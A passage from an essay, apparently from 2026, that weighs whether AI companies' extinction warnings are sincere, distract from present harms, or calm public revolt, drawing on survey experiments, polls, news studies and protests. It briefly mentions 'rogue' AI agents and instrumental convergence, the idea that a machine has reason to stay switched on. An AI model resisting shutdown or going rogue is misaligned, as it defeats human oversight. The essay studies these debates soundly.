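The AI companies' records differ too much to judge them as a group. OpenAI has publicly called for regulation, but when legislators were considering specific legislation, it asked for lighter rules or opposed strict ones. That fits Merchant's account quite well, but it also fits a company that sincerely fears superintelligence and, like most companies, dislikes being regulated. Anthropic has more often supported rules that bind it, but these were mild or became milder before it supported them.

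The charge of regulatory capture has the weakest support. In none of these cases did a company use the fear of extinction to win a law that hurt its smaller competitors. OpenAI got what it wanted in Europe by arguing that its model was not in itself high-risk. If warnings of extinction have helped the companies so little in legislation, executives have less reason to issue them falsely, and the warnings deserve more credence than Sacks would give them. How much they have helped sales is still unknown.

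We can't tell from a lobbying record what Amodei or Altman privately believes. Anthropic would have made most of the same choices so far whether it was sincere or merely shrewd, because the cautious choice has mostly been the profitable one too. Caution and profit would conflict if a law hurt Anthropic more than its rivals, or if Anthropic had to stop while a competitor overtook it. Anthropic has now said that it wouldn't stop in the second case, but a sincere company that believed Amodei's argument about careless rivals would say the same.

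Private papers would be better evidence of motive than further votes and donations. Emails released through Musk's lawsuit show that OpenAI's founders discussed the danger among themselves in 2015 and 2016, before they had anything to sell. By 2026 the companies had a great deal to sell, but nobody outside them has seen what their executives wrote to each other that year.

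## Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Critics argue that warnings like Altman's and Amodei's draw limited press coverage, legislative hearings and foundation money toward a distant catastrophe and away from people whom AI already harms. These include applicants rejected by biased programs and illustrators who lose commissions to image generators. As a result, the critics say, the companies that cause these harms face fewer questions about them. This distraction argument is a form of the function claim, so it can be true even if Altman and Amodei sincerely believe their warnings. Researchers have tested part of it.

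### Whittaker and The Nation

Meredith Whittaker is president of the Signal Foundation, which runs a private messaging app. Before that she worked at Google, where she organized staff against a Pentagon contract for drone software. She says Google forced her out in 2019, while the company says she chose to leave.

In May 2023, Meredith Whittaker responded to Geoffrey Hinton's remark that Timnit Gebru's concerns weren't as "existentially serious" as his own. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, she said she heard the remark as "Those aren't existential to me." She argued that a man with millions of dollars has little to fear from biased software, but a superintelligent machine might end his place among the world's most powerful people. Kate Crawford's joke about the apex predator made much the same point.

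The blog post *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism* excerpts at length a more careful version that Whittaker gave to Slate. Low-wage workers, Black people, women and disabled people are already at risk, she said, yet arguments about existential risk imply that everyone should wait until "the people who are most privileged now" are in danger before a risk is big enough to care about. She allowed that nobody may say this out loud, but thought it followed from the structure of the argument.

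She is making a moral claim as well as a claim about attention. The extinction argument doesn't quite fit her description, because a catastrophe that kills everyone would kill low-wage workers too, and someone can care about both extinction and biased software. But Hinton did rank Gebru's concerns below extinction.

The writer in The Nation made the claim about attention more directly, arguing that the 2023 extinction statement was drowning out stories about AI systems that companies use to steal art, control workers, expand surveillance and replace staff with algorithms and underpaid workers in the Global South. The article mentions plenty of research on these harms, which is evidence that they exist but not that newspapers had stopped covering them.

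The Nation had better evidence about who might benefit. Eric Schmidt had told NBC that month that he would rather have the existing AI companies "define reasonable boundaries" because nobody in government could get it right. Amba Kak, executive director of the AI Now Institute, told The Atlantic that the companies are really scared of "regulation today", and that talk of futuristic risks distracts from this.

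But some company executives used the distraction argument themselves. Swoboda and colleagues cite Nick Clegg, then at Meta, who said existing problems deserved full attention, and Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere and criticized the focus on doomsday scenarios. Their statements seem to count against the claim that talk of extinction helps AI companies escape scrutiny.

### What Hoes and Gilardi tested

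Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three survey experiments with 10,800 people recruited through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research.

In each experiment, one group read five headlines with short opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the texts would differ in topic but not in style.

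Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Depending on the study, they judged whether AI could cause each outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how much it would matter if it happened. The table compares people who read about extinction with the control group. A dash means the article gives no result, and an asterisk means the result remained statistically significant after correcting for the 69 hypotheses tested.

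| What people rated | Study 1: 3,000 Americans, February 2024 | Study 2: 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, May 2024 | Study 3: 4,800 Americans, June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

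Reading about extinction made people think AI somewhat more capable of causing it, though the effect was less certain when Study 3 also asked the question on a ten-point scale. Reading about extinction didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in Study 1 it slightly increased that concern. In Study 3, people in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is surprising if they took existential harm to mean human extinction.

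The drop of 0.42 in Study 2 is the one result that looks like distraction. It narrowly missed significance after the correction, with an adjusted P value of 0.051 against the usual 0.05 cutoff. Study 3 didn't reproduce it. A range estimated from Study 3's P value suggests that the true effect could plausibly lie between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4, so a large drop among Americans looks unlikely, but a small one is still possible. Half of the people in Study 2 were British, and they rated one statement of each kind, while people in Study 3 rated all of them. Either difference might explain why the results differed. Study 3 was the researchers' own replication attempt, and no other team seems to have published a direct replication.

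This design also has a problem as a measure of distraction. A distracted person may consider discrimination harmful but not think about it until someone brings it up, as the questionnaire did. An open question such as "What worries you about AI?" would better measure what the critics mean. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank risks by impact and to say whether they would sign a petition, but their short article concentrates on the ratings. The control group had also probably been exposed to the idea already, since by February 2024 most people who follow the news had probably come across warnings of extinction.

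Hoes described the result cautiously in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* went further and said the distraction claim "simply is not true". One session with five headlines can't establish that, because it can't show how reading such headlines every week for a year affects someone, or what an editor leaves out to make room for them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, similarly concludes that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

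### What newspapers covered

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) reports that after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the share of news articles about AI with at least one phrase about danger, such as a warning or a risky situation, rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent. Unexplained references to "AI risks" also became more common. This gives the critics some support, because a reader who learns only that AI is risky doesn't learn who is harming whom. But an article about a biased hiring program can also contain the word "risk", so the increase doesn't measure talk of extinction.

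Extinction has been a fairly small part of news coverage of AI's harms. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analyzed 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries that reported negative effects of AI between January 2022 and October 2024. About 7 percent mentioned existential risks, compared with 25 percent for economic risks, nearly 14 percent for privacy and 13 percent for discrimination. Less than 2 percent mentioned environmental damage, so there is a stronger case that the news neglects it than that the news neglects discrimination, but nothing in the figures suggests that coverage of extinction displaced it.

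These percentages are rough. An AI model, GPT-4o, sorted the articles, and in a test it put about one summary in seven into a plainly wrong category. The researchers also couldn't collect most of the articles they had found, often because of paywalls. And a front-page story counts the same as a paragraph on page 30.

Even frequent coverage of discrimination may not be the kind Whittaker wants. In a second study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), the same researchers found that right-wing American outlets covered discrimination and toxic content in 36 percent of their articles about AI's harms, compared with 25 percent for left-wing outlets. But some of the right-wing stories were about chatbots skewed against conservatives, or about Google's Gemini drawing the founding fathers as people of color. Left-wing outlets wrote about mortgage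 programs that discriminate against applicants of color and about a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match.

Both studies combine nearly three years of articles, so they can't show whether one topic displaced another. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) notes that there is little large-scale research on how people talk about AI. Researchers could follow the same newspapers through the spring of 2023 and check whether stories about discrimination became rarer as stories about extinction multiplied. If stories about discrimination kept their share of all news while AI coverage grew, extinction was taking space from subjects other than AI, and Whittaker's complaint would have little support.

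### Summits, grants and laws

The British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 is the best example of extinction taking up room on a limited agenda. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects closely related to extinction, and one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organizers argued that existing international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation. Swoboda and colleagues defend this choice by comparing the meeting to climate summits, which concentrate on global warming rather than habitat loss or air pollution.

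The comparison works for some harms, but a worker who labels data for a company in another country also has an international problem. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* objects that wealthy countries focus on existential risk while people in poorer ones may have more urgent harms to worry about, such as the misinformation that had spread in Kenya before chatbots. Soon after the summit, a UK House of Lords committee judged apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, so at least some legislators had heard the critics.

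Donors who worry about extinction have also paid for people to work on policy. Dustin Moskovitz's foundation, then called Open Philanthropy, funded fellowships in congressional offices and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. A senator's office may have only one person who handles AI, so it matters who pays that person. But knowing who paid a fellow doesn't tell us what advice the fellow gave, or whether the senator would otherwise have had anyone who understood AI.

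Groups that work on present harms didn't visibly lose funding because of talk of extinction in 2023. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the League $1.33 million over three years, which raised the yearly amount from about $114,000 to about $443,000. On the day the Bletchley summit opened, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work focused on AI's present effects. Extinction talk might still have kept these groups from getting more, or it might have helped them if it made donors notice AI.

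Swoboda and colleagues looked for signs that the warnings had turned politicians away from present harms and found few. One of their main examples is President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which dealt with bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs as well as catastrophic risks. Another is Governor Newsom, who in 2024 signed several California bills on deepfakes but vetoed SB 1047, the bill on catastrophes, complaining that it overlooked smaller, specialized models that might be just as dangerous. In that case, concern about other risks helped to defeat a bill on catastrophe, the opposite of what critics who call extinction talk a distraction would predict.

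The later record is more mixed. In May 2025 Donald Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which requires online platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI fakes. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the White House Accord are mainly about catastrophic risks. The accord's reported promises don't cover biased hiring software or lost wages.

Governments have weakened protections against present harms for reasons unrelated to fears of extinction. Colorado passed a law against discrimination by AI systems in 2024, then postponed it in 2025 after businesses complained about the burden. When Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, he removed its provisions on both discrimination and catastrophic risk. Legislators who want few rules for AI can neglect both kinds of harm, and company lobbying probably explains more of that neglect than fear of extinction does.

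### Where the distraction argument holds

The argument is strongest when a few people set a short agenda, as at Bletchley. Each subject they choose leaves less room for others, and someone who already worries about extinction may not notice what is missing. The argument is much weaker as an account of what the public cares about. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and communications groups, tested messages on 1,063 people and report that they responded more to threats to jobs and children than to extinction. A company that wanted to distract the public would do better to choose a subject that people respond to more.

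Calling something a distraction also assumes that it deserves less attention than it gets. Three roundtables out of four might not be excessive if AI had a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone, but even one might be too many if the chance were one in a billion. Whittaker told Fast Company that there was no evidence of consciousness in large AI models and that people could still unplug the servers. But the paperclip machine doesn't need to be conscious, and whether anyone could unplug it in time is part of the dispute. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price asked critics of extinction talk why people shouldn't worry about both kinds of risk and about the connections between them.

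Some measures could reduce both present harms and the risk of extinction. A law that made companies pay for the damage their AI systems do could cover a wrongful arrest as well as an attack like the one on Hugging Face. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present harms can make a catastrophe more likely, and Bales later made a similar argument. But Swoboda and colleagues concede that removing biased material from a model's training data may do little to prevent extinction. An official with money for only one project would have to choose between the two aims, and might do so without hearing from the people the bias harms.

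## Who fears extinction, and whether the warnings calm or stir revolt

Pollsters have asked Americans about extinction from AI many times since 2023, and the results bear on the critics' broadest claims. If extinction is a ruling-class fear, people at the top of society should feel it more strongly than people further down. If the warnings protect the powerful from revolt, they should keep the public quiet, or at least turn its anger away from the people who own the AI systems.

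Polls can show how fear varies among ordinary Americans, but almost nothing about billionaires. To judge whether the warnings prevent revolt, we also need to look at what people have done. In 2025 and 2026, people signed a petition against superintelligence and fought data centers, and at least one person threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's house.

### How many people are afraid

Four American polls from 2026 disagree widely. In YouGov's *AI* (2026), people rated their concern that AI would end the human race. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll for the magazine The Argument about whether extinction was likely. In a poll for Politico, the research firm Public First asked people how big the risk was. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that this poll took place in the three days after Dario Amodei published his September essay. Quinnipiac University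 Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came out at the end of September.

| Poll | When and who | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain | May–June, 3,008 registered voters | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| YouGov | March–April, 1,099 adult citizens | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 45% |
| Politico, in The Blaze | September, 2,064 adults | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% |
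| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 September, adults | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

Much of the spread probably comes from the wording. Someone can be somewhat concerned about something that "could potentially" happen without thinking it at all likely, so calling extinction likely is a much stronger claim. The two September polls also followed a summer of news about rogue agents, so some of the difference may come from people changing their minds.

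Mentioning AI in a survey question may raise the share of people who say they are worried. Blue Rose Research (2026) found that 56 percent of voters worried that they or a relative would lose a job in the next year because of AI, but only 52 percent worried about job loss in the next year when the question gave no cause. If these answers were consistent forecasts, the first figure could not be higher than the second, because losing a job to AI is one way of losing a job. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it* thought the wording of YouGov's extinction question probably biased its results too.

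Polls that repeat the same question at least show how concern changes over time. In 2023, 46 percent of the 20,810 adults YouGov surveyed were concerned about AI ending the human race. The figure had fallen to 36 percent by late 2024, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI*, and had risen to 45 percent by spring 2026.

The increase since then is partly political. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in September 2026 among liberals, but went from 45 to 44 percent among conservatives. Liberals' wealth relative to conservatives' did not change nearly enough to explain this. A more likely reason is that Donald Trump had sided with the companies against regulation, though the poll can't show that.

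### Fear by income and education

YouGov's spring poll is the most useful for the critics' argument because it breaks down answers to the extinction question by family income and education. The table also includes a question from the same poll about AI's effects on society.

| | Under $50,000 | $50,000–100,000 | Over $100,000 | No degree | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned about extinction | 49% | 44% | 43% | 46% | 43% |
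| Not sure | 20% | 14% | 11% | 22% | 10% |
| Concerned, among those with an opinion | 60% | 51% | 48% | 59% | 47% |
| Expect AI's effects on society to be positive | 24% | 34% | 44% | 25% | 42% |

In the poll, fear of extinction was six percentage points more common among poorer people than richer ones, which is the opposite of what the critics would predict. But the difference could easily be due to chance. Only 410 respondents had family incomes under $50,000 and 254 had incomes over $100,000, so the margin of error on the difference is about ten points.

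The gap doubles to about twelve points and is harder to attribute to chance if we leave out the people who weren't sure, though someone who answers "not sure" may be more frightened than someone who says "not very concerned". With or without them, the results don't support Stephen Cave's suggestion that people outside the elite might worry less about superintelligence, or Kate Crawford's joke that affluent men fear it because nothing else preys on them.

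Income is much more closely linked to hope about AI than to fear of extinction. People in the highest income group were nearly twice as likely as those in the lowest to expect AI to be good for society. A theory of class interest should predict roughly this, because people with savings and shares have more to gain, but critics of the extinction warnings have made a different prediction.

Other research gives no clear picture of class either. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) summarizes studies in which people with less formal education were more apprehensive about AI. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) concludes that neither education nor income has shown a consistent pattern. Clearer Thinking, which runs studies of how people reason, tested whether twelve traits, including household income and self-described class, predicted concern about AI. Only being a woman and being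 spiritual did.

Travis M. writes in *Study Report* that the data came from October 2025. The researchers averaged sixteen worries, so the result is not about extinction alone. Still, spiritual people worried more, which fits the religious explanation of the warnings a little better than the one about revolt.

None of these surveys measures the views of a ruling class. Two schoolteachers can have a family income of $100,000. A perfectly random sample of 1,099 adults would include about eleven people from the richest 1 percent and almost certainly no billionaires. We know billionaires' views from their public remarks, and they disagree with each other, as Elon Musk and Marc Andreessen do. A critic can therefore still argue that the owners of the largest companies have a special fear of their own, but not that ordinary people don't fear extinction.

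Many pollsters don't publish the figures needed to compare fear of extinction across classes. The Blaze asked Politico for more detail on who had answered its poll and got no reply before its deadline. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026), a survey of 1,320 adults, breaks down answers by party, age and AI use, but not by income or occupation.

### People who work with the technology

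Surveys by occupation are rarer still. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, 43 percent of people who had ever worked in the technology industry were concerned that a technology would end the human race, compared with 41 percent of everyone. Those workers made up 16 percent of the 2,177 people in the sample, or about 350 people, according to YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026). They may include people who repaired laptops or answered customers' calls. Respondents who were thinking of nuclear weapons would also have answered yes.

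Surveys of AI researchers are more informative. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 of them how likely AI was to lead to human extinction or something similarly bad and permanent. The median answer was 5 percent. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), a blog post, contrasts this with a University College London survey in which researchers named their own concerns and only 3 percent mentioned existential risk.

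The two results are compatible, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5 percent when asked for a number and still think first of misinformation or surveillance. Similarly, 27 percent of voters in Jain's poll thought extinction was likely, but only 6 percent put AI among their two most important issues.

More than a quarter of voters in 2026 were gloomier than the typical researcher had been in 2023. If the fear spread downward from the industry, many members of the public now believe it more strongly than the people who build the systems. The comparison is rough because the researchers answered almost three years before the Hugging Face attack.

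Whether people fear extinction may depend more on knowing the argument than on having money. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, including safety researchers, academics and engineers. According to Intelligibberish, only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to stay switched on and gather resources. It also reports that the least worried experts hadn't engaged with such ideas. The public showed a similar pattern in late 2024, when 49 percent of those who said they knew a great deal about AI feared extinction.

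Understanding the problem may make people worried, as believers say, but people who are already worried also read more about it, and those who find the idea silly have little reason to learn its vocabulary.

### Different fears behind the same answer

Blix and Glimmer think that a story about an unstoppable machine can mean one thing to an owner and another to a worker. Similar percentages don't refute this. An investor and a warehouse worker may both tick "somewhat concerned" when he is imagining software that disobeys him and she is imagining losing her job. They could also both be imagining the same thing, such as the machines in *Terminator*.

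Pollsters have come closest to separating these fears by asking whether people worry more about AI itself or about people misusing it. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52 percent were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33 percent about autonomous AI agents. An Anthropic survey also found that Americans worry far more about misuse than about AI going rogue, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs*.

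This doesn't show whether people fear owners, because someone who uses AI to do harm could be a terrorist, a hacker or a foreign government as easily as an employer. In YouGov's spring poll, 74 percent were concerned about the concentration of power in technology companies, compared with 45 percent who were concerned about extinction. Among people with an opinion, 89 percent of the richest group and 87 percent of the poorest were concerned about that concentration of power, so well-off and poor Americans seem to share a distrust of the companies.

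### Whether the warnings have kept people quiet

There is little sign that warnings of extinction make people passive or make them trust the experts in charge, though some should have appeared by now if they did. In Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023, and has stayed at about that level since. The pause letter and the extinction statement both came out in 2023, but that was also the first full year of ChatGPT. The warnings may therefore have had little to do with the rise, but they evidently didn't reassure the public overall.

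By the end of September 2026, after several more months of warnings, 74 percent of Americans told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Seventy-seven percent wanted the companies to slow down or stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 86 percent wanted independent safety standards even if these delayed the technology.

A critic could reply that threatened owners should want people to demand safety standards, because such standards leave the ownership of AI unchanged. People who might have called for higher taxes on the companies, or for a share in them, would call for audits instead. This argument is stronger than the claim that warnings calm people, but it requires that the warnings create the demand for safety standards, and the message tests suggest that they mostly don't.

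In *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), the research firm Engagious tested arguments for six policies, including a "kill switch" for AI in a crisis and more say for citizens over data centers. People supported the policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. When the firm cited warnings by Musk, Altman and Amodei as a reason to worry, liberals found the argument fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a message test by Trippenbach and colleagues, extinction was the weakest theme in every demographic group.

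Nobody knows how angry people would have been without the warnings. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments on attention didn't measure anger at owners or support for taxing them.

### A petition without the chief executives

The October 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence carried the extinction warning well outside the industry. The first signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and Meghan, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and the right-wing commentators Glenn Beck and Steve Bannon. Altman, Amodei and Musk did not sign.

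The Future of Life Institute, which organized the statement, polled 2,000 American adults at about the same time. It reported that 64 percent wanted nobody to build superhuman AI, either at all or until it was proved safe and controllable. Only 5 percent favored fast development without regulation. The institute campaigns for a ban, so it has an interest in that result, and few people will say they want something built before it is safe. But the later polls by Quinnipiac and Politico, which had no campaign to support, also found that many more people favored slowing or pausing than carrying on.

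Wealthy people also helped to pay for the statement. Musk gave the institute $10 million in 2015, and much of its later money came from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. But if the statement's request had been met, the owners of the leading AI companies would have had to give up their main plan for the future.

Bannon, a former Goldman Sachs banker who became Trump's chief strategist, shares few political aims with Senator Bernie Sanders, a democratic socialist, but their positions on AI are close. Bannon put his name to the ban, and in September 2026 Sanders proposed a bill to prohibit superintelligence. Both also warned of job losses in 2025. Bannon said AI would wipe out entry-level office work for people under 30, and Sanders published a report estimating that nearly 100 million American jobs could disappear within a decade. In December 2025 Sanders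 called for a halt to building new data centers, partly so that the benefits of AI wouldn't all go to the richest 1 percent.

Sanders and Bannon both treat their fear of superintelligence as one more reason to oppose the AI companies. If the warnings were supposed to distract populists from billionaires, they failed with two of the best-known populists in the country. The two men's agreement may not go far, since Sanders wants a shorter working week and a tax on robots, and Bannon seems unlikely to campaign for either. But they can both support a ban on superintelligence without agreeing about anything else.

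### Power bills, jobs and wealth

Most people who oppose data centers give reasons unrelated to extinction. In a Quinnipiac poll of 1,397 adults in March 2026, 65 percent opposed building an AI data center in their community. Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026) lists electricity costs (72 percent) and water use (64 percent) as the most common reasons.

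Local campaigns raise much the same concerns. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large data center project after residents objected that the desert city couldn't spare the water and that their power bills would rise. The same month St. Charles, Missouri, stopped considering new data centers for a year, after residents worried about how one would affect their drinking water.

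Amodei's warnings may have fed opposition to data centers, as Gavin Baker complained, by making people more likely to distrust the companies, but someone worried about a well or an electricity bill has reason to object without those warnings. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* is probably closer to the truth in describing fear of extinction and opposition to data centers as "two distinct channels of opposition directed at the same thing".

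Jobs are the other large grievance. The March poll, published as Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that seven in ten Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and that the youngest adults were the most pessimistic. Blue Rose found that 77 percent of voters worried that AI would eliminate whole industries faster than new ones could replace them, and 72 percent worried about lower wages for people like them. Fifty-six percent distrusted promises from government and technology industry leaders that AI would benefit everyone, while 36 percent trusted such promises.

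Young people's opinion of AI has worsened fastest. Gallup (2026) found that 47 percent of adults under 30 thought AI did more harm than good, up from 36 percent a year earlier. Young people also have the least seniority to protect them if employers stop hiring.

Writers disagree about how much of the backlash is specifically about AI. Precariat Musings' *The anti-AI backlash is an anti-elite backlash* (2026) quotes Jasmine Sun, who uses the term "AI populism" for the view that out-of-touch billionaires are forcing AI on an unwilling public so they can lay people off and watch them. Brian Merchant answers that this is ordinary populism, and that people see AI as an extension of a system that was already unfair. In both descriptions, the quarrel is mainly about wealth and power, and extinction is a side issue.

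Some protesters do care mainly about extinction. In September 2025 the activist Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside the San Francisco office of Amodei's company, Anthropic, demanding that it stop racing to build ever more powerful AI. He was warning of the same danger as Amodei. But protesters like him are few compared with the crowds that turn up at a council meeting about a data center.

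Jain's poll suggests why. A quarter of all voters think AI will probably wipe out humanity but don't count it among the two issues that matter most to them. Voters get an electricity bill every month, but Jain thinks they will treat the danger of extinction as theoretical until they see its effects in their own lives.

### The attack on Altman's house

Fear of extinction may also have led to violence. In the spring of 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco. Prosecutors charged a twenty-year-old Texan, who is also accused of then going to OpenAI's headquarters and hitting its glass doors with a chair. According to Gizmodo, police said he was carrying an anti-AI document that suggested he was worried about existential threats. He had reportedly also called for "Luigi'ing some tech CEOs", a reference to Luigi Mangione, who is charged with murdering the head of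 a health insurance company. Two days after the firebombing, someone apparently fired a gun near the house. Police arrested two people but released them, and no motive is known.

If the reports about the document are right, a warning that supposedly protects owners contributed to an attack on one of them. The remark about Mangione makes the motive less clear, because many who cheered Mangione on were angry about the cost of health care, and the attacker could have both hated rich executives and feared extinction. One attacker is very little evidence about the public, but his case does show that the warnings don't reliably turn anger away from the people who issue them.

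OpenAI's Chris Lehane called some of the talk about AI irresponsible, adding that such ideas "do have consequences" and that "doomers" had a very dark view of humanity. But his boss, Sam Altman, had signed the extinction statement and had joked in 2015 that AI would "probably, most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world". If talk of doom causes violence, Altman bears more responsibility than most of the people Lehane was criticizing.

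Lehane's remarks also show that a company can benefit from blaming the warnings. After an attack, it is easy to make anyone who says AI may kill people sound like an accomplice. Critics who think talk of extinction always serves the companies have to explain why a company spokesman wanted less of it.

### Executives who changed their tone

Other executives began to sound more conciliatory as the hostility grew. Wilkins gives examples in *AI Billionaires Are Starting to Get Scared*. Jeff Bezos said that the bottom half of American earners should pay no federal income tax. Musk promoted a "universal high income", which the government would pay to everyone. Altman promoted a "universal basic compute", which would give everyone a share in what OpenAI produces. Wilkins notes that none of them suggested shutting AI down, and he thinks they may be trying to prevent a violent revolt by people who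 have lost their jobs.

The timing supports him less than it seems to. Musk was already talking about a universal high income in 2023. Altman was talking about universal basic compute in 2024 and had paid for research on a basic income years before that. Bezos's proposal is newer, but he isn't known for warning of extinction.

Even if Wilkins is right that some billionaires fear a revolt, they discuss it fairly openly, as a problem of unemployed people who need money, and propose checks and tax cuts to deal with it. Ideology critics usually look for hidden fears because the people who have them can't admit to them. A billionaire who says in public that the government will have to pay people whose jobs he has automated doesn't obviously need a story about an AI destroying humanity to make paperclips to express that worry.

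The columnist Michelle Goldberg, whom Precariat Musings also quotes, suggests that technology billionaires would be less likely to announce mass unemployment if they felt that public opinion could restrain them. She thinks they had been speaking so freely because they weren't afraid of the public at all. If so, they lacked the fear on which the revolt reading mainly depends.

Some executives later dropped the softer tone. The Blaze reports that in September Amodei called for a slowdown and Altman agreed that it was time to pace AI development. Both must have known by then how unpopular their industry was, and Altman spoke only a few months after the firebomb. An executive who thought such talk endangered his family had a strong reason to keep quiet, so Altman's statement is some evidence that he was sincere.

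### Captain Swing

The economic historian Joachim Voth doubts that anger over AI will lead to anything like a revolt. *What history can teach us about AI backlash* (Wyler, 2026) describes Voth's comparison of that anger with the Captain Swing riots, named after the invented leader whose name was signed to threatening letters to English farmers. On 28 August 1830, about 400 farm laborers in Kent destroyed their landlord's threshing machine. More than 3,000 incidents of unrest followed across England over two years. The laborers were also protesting against low wages, the Poor Law and the local men who ran their lives.

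Voth and his colleague Bruno Caprettini collected data on where farmers had bought threshing machines. Riots were significantly more likely in parishes that got the machines early. There was less rioting where laborers could find other work, and the machines caused more of it where landowners had already impoverished laborers by enclosing land.

Voth thinks two conditions for a revolt are missing today. AI hasn't put large numbers of people out of work, and perhaps never will. The people whose jobs are at risk also have too little in common to organize. The farm laborers of neighboring parishes had the same skills, employers and grievances, but he doubts that an office worker at the insurer Swiss Re shares much with a programmer who can retrain.

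Some office workers resist on their own. Wyler repeats a newspaper's figure that nearly 30 percent of knowledge workers in the United States, Britain and Europe, and 44 percent of the youngest, are sabotaging their employer's AI strategy. This may be an early sign of revolt, but that depends heavily on what counts as sabotage, since quietly ignoring the company chatbot is much milder than destroying property.

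Extinction is, in theory, the common cause that Voth can't find, since it would kill office workers, programmers and their bosses alike. But the laborers of 1830 broke machines that had already taken their winter work, and nobody has yet lost anything to extinction. By the time people could see it happening, it might be too late for riots to prevent it.

A data center is much more like a threshing machine. It stands in one place where everyone nearby can see it, and its neighbors share worries about water and electricity bills. Unlike most farm laborers in 1830, these neighbors can vote. Residents of Tucson and St. Charles got what they wanted by going to city hall, without damaging any property.
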